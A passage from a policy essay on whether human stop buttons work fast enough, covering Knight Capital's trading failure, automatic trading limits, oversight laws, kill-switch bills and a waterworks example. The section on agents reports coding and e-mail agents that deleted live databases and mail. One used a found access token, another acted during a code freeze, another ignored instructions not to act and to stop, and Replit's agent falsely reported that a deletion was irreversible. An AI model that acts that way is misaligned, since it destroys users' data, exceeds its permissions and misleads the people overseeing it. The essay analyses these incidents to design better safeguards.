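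These provisions set no minimum veto window and don't require anyone to compare the window with how long operators take. Hawley similarly complains that nobody clearly defined an older requirement for "positive human control" and that it had little effect on how the Army built or used its systems. The word "appropriate" allows a designer to give operators more time for an uncertain target than for an obvious missile, but it also allows a designer to decide that one minute is enough for a tired operator.

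A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary in June that a hasty revision could limit operators' ability to use judgement. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against US troops (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Authority alone would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, so a more useful rule would require the military to test crews with false tracks and failed IFF signals and measure how many stop the launch in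 time.

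## Trading systems and software agents

A Patriot launch is a single act, so an operator who vetoes it too late achieves nothing. Software can also do all its harm in one act, such as deleting a database, but often it repeats a small harmful act thousands of times. Each bad trade or deleted e-mail then has its own deadline for intervention, so someone who is much too slow to prevent the first can still prevent most of the rest.

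### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed that morning's events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

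Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new function activated the old one on that server.

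Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code, so the server kept trading after it had filled each order. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

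The first visible sign came about an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the first bad trade. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. They couldn't tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

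Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because those servers still had the old code, which new orders then activated.

Knight's staff were trying to repair the router, so they had to know which server was at fault and why. They could have disconnected the whole router knowing only that it was trading wrongly. Some hesitation is understandable, since the router carried about 1 per cent of all US share trading and most of its servers were working. But the SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

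Even if Knight had taken five minutes to disconnect the router, it would have saved roughly $400 million, assuming the loss grew steadily at about $10 million a minute. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its unwanted positions.

### Kill switches, alerts and automatic limits

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at trading venues in an emergency. It does not undo completed trades. Firms must also be able to block new orders, since the algorithm may keep sending them after the existing ones are cancelled.

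Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this kind of information when they tried to find the source of the trades.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, in the UK financial regulator's (FCA's) copy, also makes the trader in charge responsible for monitoring an algorithm in real time. The monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

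These rules cover more of the time test than most stop duties do, but they set no deadline for the person who receives the alert. Suppose Knight's staff had received an alert after five seconds and taken another minute to disconnect the router. At its average rate, the router would have made about 96,000 unwanted trades and built up positions of $160 million. That would still have been a serious accident, but only about 2 per cent the size of the actual one.

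The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, relies less on people. It requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous, for example because of their price or because they duplicate other orders. A computer makes these checks before an order reaches the market, so nobody has to react to a bad order to stop it.

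Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic block would have stopped the router within the first second, before anyone could have understood an alert.

The market-access rule already applied to Knight, and the company had concluded that it complied. Its initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One automatic control limited the prices of orders, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

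### Agents that deleted data

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer. The EU's AI Act usually doesn't require human oversight of agents that manage files or e-mail.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working on a test version of the software. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the delete request.

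Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted the database and its backups on Railway, which led to a 30-hour outage. The user could no longer stop the deletion once Railway's computers had accepted the request.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his project, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A faster stop button wouldn't have helped him, because he found out only after the database was gone.

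In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads work on AI alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She asked it to suggest e-mails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 e-mails. Yue noticed in time to save some of her data.

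Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had repeatedly told it to stop. The agent had lost her original instruction when its software condensed the earlier conversation to save space. Neither account gives the time she needed, but she had noticed the problem and decided what to do before she started running, so most of the remaining delay came from the controls.

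Another deletion ran for four minutes before the user stopped it, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post that cites the user's bug report. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was clearing temporary files at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. A mistake with quotation marks left the folder name in its command blank, so the command began deleting everything it could reach, including files on the computer's Windows drives.

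When files began to disappear, the agent twice tried to stop the deletion. A safety filter blocked both attempts because it classified them as interference with work in progress. The user finally shut down the whole Linux environment where the command was running. The society lost about 15 per cent of its archive, including the only photographs of some heritage sites.

These accounts come largely from the affected users, and someone who stops an agent after one deleted file has little reason to write about it, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how often people intervene successfully. They do show several ways a person can be too late even while sitting at the computer or holding a phone.

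### What ten seconds can cost

Suppose an agent makes two irreversible calls a second, where a *call* is an instruction to another program, and its supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice and stop it:

**calls completed before the stop = 2 × 10 = 20**

Whether this is a good result depends on how many calls the agent would otherwise have made.

| Calls the agent would have made | Completed before the stop | Prevented |
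|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 180 (90%) |
| 7,200 (one hour) | 20 | 7,180 (99.7%) |

With the same button, the supervisor prevents none of the loss in the first row and nearly all of it in the last. To limit the loss to five calls, she would have to stop the agent within 2.5 seconds. Drivers in experiments take slightly longer than that on average to take over, even though most of the experiments alert them.

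Ten seconds is also optimistic for someone doing other work while the agent runs. If she looks back at the screen only after five minutes, the agent will have made 600 calls.

The number of calls an agent makes can be a misleading measure of damage, however, because one call may delete a single e-mail or an entire database. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in that time. That rate, about 470 files a second, would be hard to guess from watching the agent issue a few commands. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, a supervisor who stopped it after 10 seconds would have lost nearly 4,700 files but saved the other 90 per cent.

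### What an interruption leaves running

Coding agents typically let users refuse permission before an action or interrupt it while it is running. Claude Code asks permission before many sensitive operations, but users can reduce the number of requests. Anthropic describes a mode that automatically approves file edits and certain commands within the project's folder, including the command that deletes files. In this mode, the user is on the loop for those deletions and has to catch a mistake while it is happening.

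Many people will understandably let an agent act without asking for permission each time, since it can ask dozens of times an hour and approving every request unread would protect them only slightly more.

Permission settings may also cover less than a user expects. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, describes an agent that deleted a user's documents. According to the reply, the protection for files outside a project applies only to the agent's editing tools, not to delete commands that the agent runs in a terminal. On Macs, a further barrier restricts those commands, but Windows had no equivalent, so a command there could delete anything the user could.

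Interrupting a software agent also may not stop everything it has started. In Claude Code, for example, the user can press Escape to stop the model from choosing further actions, but a command it has already started may be running as a separate process, and another company's server may already have accepted a request. The agent may also have started other agents or scheduled a task for later. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's message that a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes.

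A typed instruction to stop is weaker still, because it is just more text for the model to process, and the model may fail to act on it, as Yue found. A real stop button must work outside the model and end the processes the agent has started, much as a factory machine's emergency stop must also halt dangerous connected equipment.

### Pausing, revoking access and undoing

*Pausing* an agent prevents its next action. It is the mildest remedy, because the user can check what the agent has done and let it continue if nothing is wrong. But a paused agent keeps its passwords and tokens, and someone still has to find everything it started.

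*Revoking access* means cancelling those passwords and tokens so that other services refuse the agent's requests. This works even if nobody can find the process sending them. Knight could have done something similar by cutting the router's connection to the exchanges, without knowing which server was faulty. But an agent may have access its user has forgotten about, like the token on the PocketOS user's computer. Revoking a token also doesn't stop a command that is deleting files on the user's own disk.

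*Undoing* reverses an action that has already happened. It is the only one of the three that helps after a single fast deletion.

| | Knight's unwanted trades | PocketOS's database | Yue's e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Prevents further trades if staff pause every faulty server | Works only before the request | Saves the remaining e-mails |
| **Revoking access** | Prevents further trades from any server | Works only before the request | Saves the remaining e-mails |
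| **Undoing** | Largely unavailable, because other traders were on the other side | Restores the data if a copy survives | Restores the e-mails if the mail service has kept them |

When designers make an action reversible, people have longer to intervene. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only one made through the website's dashboard. Deletion requests sent by other software, including agents, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this to a customer who had lost a database on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

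Railway recovered PocketOS's data anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then extended the 48-hour period to deletion requests from software. If an agent deletes a customer's data in nine seconds, as happened to PocketOS, the customer now has two days to notice.

People can restore what an agent deletes only if the agent can't delete the copies too. A single request deleted both PocketOS's database and its backups on Railway. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. He got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

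The Mythic Society had less success with recovery software. The software could list the names of the deleted files, but the computer's solid-state drives had already erased their contents to make room for new data.

Users also shouldn't rely on an agent's account of whether they can undo something. Lemkin seems to have believed a message from Replit's agent that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database, and Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

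Even a generous period for undoing an action can run out before anyone notices the problem. A company will notice within minutes if its whole database disappears, because its software will stop working. But if an agent deletes a few hundred old invoices, nobody may look for them until the end of the month, long after a 48-hour undo period has ended.

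## What to require when a person cannot be fast enough

If the time test shows that people will usually press a stop button too late, a law can instead require a safeguard that doesn't depend on faster reactions, such as a two-day period for undoing deletions. But every safeguard has drawbacks, and some do harm when used in the wrong situation.

### What each safeguard costs

Slowing a machine down gives the supervisor more time and often reduces the harm as well. But a slower machine gets less work done every day, which costs its owner money. Delaying an action costs less if nobody needs the result immediately. Few people mind if a deletion takes effect two days later, but shutting a gas valve after an earthquake shouldn't be delayed by even two minutes.

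Making an action reversible takes storage space and can reduce privacy, because a customer who deletes her medical records may want them gone immediately. Injuries cannot be reversed, and completed trades usually can't be either.

If an AI system needs a person's approval before it acts, she has no deadline to miss, but each action has to wait for her. California's legislature has twice considered requiring such approval for critical infrastructure. Senate Bill 833, as analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), would have required a human to approve each action that an AI system proposed for infrastructure run by state agencies. If approval was "substantially disruptive", the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead. This exception was probably unavoidable, but approval is most disruptive for fast systems, which can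 also do the most damage between reviews. A person would still have had to monitor the systems under the exception in real time, but might well have been too slow to stop them.

The Assembly held that bill up, according to E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced Senate Bill 1011 in February 2026. Its first version required human approval for every output of a utility's "high-risk" automated systems. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) warned that this could prevent utilities from using two devices that protect people. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line, and restores it if the fault was temporary. An automatic gas valve can shut off a pipeline when sensors detect an earthquake. This version would also have made utilities run high-risk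 systems in a trial mode for 18 months, and it didn't make clear whether this applied to equipment already in use.

The committee's objection is convincing for switching power off, since an unnecessary power cut usually does less harm than a live cable on dry grass. It is weaker for switching power back on. A narrower rule could let the machine cut the power by itself but require an engineer's approval to restore it on days when the fire risk is high. Customers would have longer power cuts on those days.

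An alert is often the cheapest safeguard, but it works only if something detects the fault first, and it does little for operators who already get too many alerts.

An automatic stop is usually the fastest option, but it will sometimes stop the machine for no reason, so the law has to settle whether a person may cancel it. In 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from a reactor. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how they thought there was too much water and switched off pumps that the safety system had started. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

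Whether cancelling a safeguard should be harder than triggering one depends on whether the machine does more harm by acting wrongly or by failing to act. The accident at Three Mile Island suggests making cancellation harder, for example by requiring two people to agree. But the 737 MAX crashes suggest it should be easy, because the pilots urgently needed to switch off software that was pushing the nose down.

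A regulator can also limit the conditions in which a system operates, as the UN did when it first allowed automated lane keeping only at up to 60 km/h. The limit makes the product less useful, and it works best if the machine enforces it. Forbidding a use altogether sacrifices the most benefit, particularly if the system would have prevented human mistakes. The May 2026 version of Senate Bill 1011, on GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would let California's utilities regulator ban an AI model that makes the electricity or gas supply less safe, reliable or affordable.

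A ban can also apply only to handing control to a person. Elish recounts that Google's self-driving car programme decided it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing the hardest situations to a human, and changed its focus.

### Choosing a safeguard

The choice depends mainly on how much time the hazard leaves and whether it is safe to stop.

| Time available | Stopping is safe | Stopping is dangerous |
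|---|---|---|
| **Under 10 seconds** | Slow the machine down or make it stop automatically, with a stop button as a backup | Limit what the machine can physically do and give it an automatic fallback; without a good fallback, restrict where it operates or forbid the use |
| **10 seconds to a minute** | Alert and stop button if tests show that slow operators are in time; otherwise an automatic stop | Early alert, and an automatic fallback that starts unless the person takes over |
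| **Several minutes or more** | Alert and stop button; make actions reversible if people may notice the harm late | Alert, a trained person with authority to override, and a backup system she can switch to |

The boundaries are rough. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle, a slow driver without an alert needed 8.7 seconds even with the brake pedal under her foot, so a limit of 10 seconds leaves very little to spare. A minute can also be too short if the operator lacks information, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado. For hazards that leave one or two minutes, the middle row is the safer choice.

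Some harmful acts, such as deleting a database, happen without warning. An automatic stop may not help either, because nothing identifies the software's own command as a mistake. For these acts, the law should generally require approval or a delay, unless waiting is likely to lead to deaths.

### An AI system that runs a waterworks

Suppose an AI system controls the valves, pumps and chlorine at a waterworks, and one operator supervises it from a control room. She has a stop button that returns everything to manual control.

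If the system closes a valve too fast on a main 3 kilometres long, the moving water stops abruptly and the pressure jumps. With water flowing at 2 metres per second and pressure waves travelling through it at 1,000 metres per second:

**pressure surge = density × wave speed × flow speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 pascals, or 20 bar**

A surge this large could burst the main. It reaches its full height if the valve closes within 6 seconds, the time a pressure wave takes to travel along the pipe and back. The operator is unlikely to notice and react that quickly. But a gearbox that makes the valve take at least 60 seconds to close cuts the surge to about 2 bar (20 × 6 ÷ 60), whatever command the software sends. The drawback is that the valve also takes at least a minute to shut off the water if the main bursts for some other reason.

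The system might also close a pump's inlet and leave the pump running. If the pump overheats after 40 seconds, an operator at her desk could probably respond to an alarm in time, but she may be away from it. A switch that cuts the power to a dry pump is cheap, and stopping the pump is safe because the waterworks has a tank of 2,000 cubic metres and the town uses 500 cubic metres an hour. There is therefore little reason to rely on the operator.

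Finally, suppose the system misreads a sensor and raises the chlorine in the water entering the tank from 1 to 10 milligrams per litre. The water mixes with what is already there, so the concentration leaving the tank rises gradually. After *t* hours, it is:

**chlorine = 10 − 9 × e^(−t ÷ 4)**

The chlorine concentration passes a limit of 4 milligrams per litre after about 1.6 hours. An operator who gets an alert has time to take a sample, phone a colleague and press the button. But if she turns the chlorine off completely at that point, the concentration falls to 0.2 milligrams per litre about 12 hours later, which may be too little to keep the water safe. She therefore needs a backup, such as a simple pump that adds a fixed dose. The alert should come from a separate sensor, because the AI system's own sensor gave it misleading readings.

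An early version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required backups of this kind. Operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure would have had to test a plan for running it without AI and be able to return it to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The legislature removed both duties, which MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes as softening the rules. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator needs only a reasonable risk management policy, and can write it after the system is running.

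### The case against a right that is usually too late

Some critics think a stop button that rarely works is worse than none. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human supervisor, and that they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

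Green's objection goes beyond speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which he and Yiling Chen gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. The experiment tested their judgement, so a longer veto window wouldn't necessarily have helped.

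Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Uber crash in Tempe. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

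The case only partly fits Elish's argument, because the operator was watching a television show and an attentive driver might have reacted in time. But Uber had chosen to put only one person in the car and rarely checked its recordings of operators. A court that looks only at the final six seconds will miss Uber's part in the crash.

Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The public blamed the machine, probably in part because the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Records of exactly when an alert sounded and when the operator pressed the button could help investigators reach a fair conclusion sooner.

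The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between provider and deployer, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. If a confusing alarm and an overworked operator together cause an accident, each company can blame the other, and both can blame the operator. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but doesn't require anyone to be present. Until late 2027, it argues, only contracts are likely to determine whether a person can actually step in. The operator usually has no say in those contracts.

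Even an operator with enough time may have reasons not to act. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. An employee whose manager counts every unnecessary stop against her will probably wait until she is sure a stop is needed.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of a stop button can accept most of this evidence and still want one. A supervisor who is too slow to save the first files from a software agent may still save the rest. A clear legal power also settles who may press the button, so an employee doesn't lose time asking permission.

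The duty to provide a stop also puts pressure on manufacturers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a legal argument that courts could treat an AI system as a defective product if its design makes effective human oversight difficult. If courts accept it, an injured person could sue the manufacturer over a stop button that was too slow, instead of blaming the operator for pressing it late. However, in February 2025 the EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove.

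Another argument for a stop button is that it also covers failures nobody predicted. An automatic stop responds only to problems its designers anticipated, and Cruise's designers evidently hadn't prepared their taxi for a pedestrian trapped underneath. A person who sees something strange can stop a machine without knowing what has gone wrong.

In the US, this debate is now about the most powerful AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model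 down or moving services that depend on it to a backup. These steps matter because a sudden shutdown could disrupt a hospital or a power grid.

The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill in the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), arguing that good science fiction makes for bad policy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit the oversight system itself, and a switch that shuts down a widely used model would be an attractive target.

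Such laws also might not settle who has authority. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. Clear authority wouldn't be enough either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US authorities couldn't lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough to stop it. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent incidents on-site backup power kept data centres going when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who decides and too little on how to carry out the decision.

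The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the harm the critics describe comes from treating the button as a safeguard when it isn't one. Machinery law already avoids this by requiring an emergency stop but not letting the manufacturer rely on it. AI law could likewise require a company to provide the button without letting the company count it as protection against any hazard that develops too fast for a slow operator. Courts could also presume that an operator wasn't at fault if most trained people would have been too late.

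Even with this compromise, a passenger who sees someone with a thumb on a button will probably feel safer, whatever the company's documents say. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that a supervisor's presence alone can create an illusion of control.

### Should a statute state a number of seconds?

An inspector can use a stopwatch to check whether a company meets a requirement stated in seconds. Examples are the UN's 10-second rule for automated cars and the EU's 5-second rule for trading alerts. A company that gives its operators 3 seconds when the rule requires 10 can't claim afterwards that this was "effective" or "reasonable".

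Vague wording can also let legislators avoid the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to contest a government order, and would give the government five days to decide. The Act sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. An earlier version of Senate Bill 1011 required that the people who review AI decisions have "sufficient information, time, and access to data". The May 2026 amendments removed that clause, and the bill went to the inactive file ten days later at McNerney's request.

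People copy a number that suits one kind of system to others where it doesn't fit. Ten seconds may be enough for many drivers who hear an alert, but it would not help someone stop the valve at the waterworks, and it is far too short for checking a chlorine reading. A number can also be wrong from the start. US guidance assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond in four seconds, which was too optimistic.

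A fixed takeover time can even create a moral crumple zone. Elish explains that under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover still fails, only the pilot is left to blame, even if hardly anyone could have managed in that time. A carmaker could similarly argue that the driver had the full 10 seconds to take over.

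A better statute would specify the test and leave the number of seconds to rules for each industry. For example, it could require a time limit T within which 95 per cent of trained operators stop the machine, and require that 95 per cent of hazards of the relevant type leave at least T to act. At most 10 per cent of interventions would then come too late, even in the worst case, where slow operators and fast hazards never coincide. If the two times are independent and follow log-normal distributions with the same spread, the figure is about 1 per cent. For hazards that can kill, the statute could require both figures to be 99 per cent.

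The operators in these tests shouldn't know when the fault will come, since pilots who were warned of a stall responded in half the time. They should also be doing their normal job, with the usual number of screens to watch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cautions that standard evaluation methods may not capture how oversight works in a real organisation, so regulators would need to compare the test results with records from real use.

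Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the plan. A regulator could apply the same principle to private companies by assuming that a stop button is too slow until tests show otherwise.

Small companies may find such tests expensive. A regulator could publish cautious default times for them, such as 60 seconds for an operator in a control room, and let any company replace the default with a time it has measured itself. If someone applied that number to an industry it didn't suit, the first company there to test its operators could correct it.
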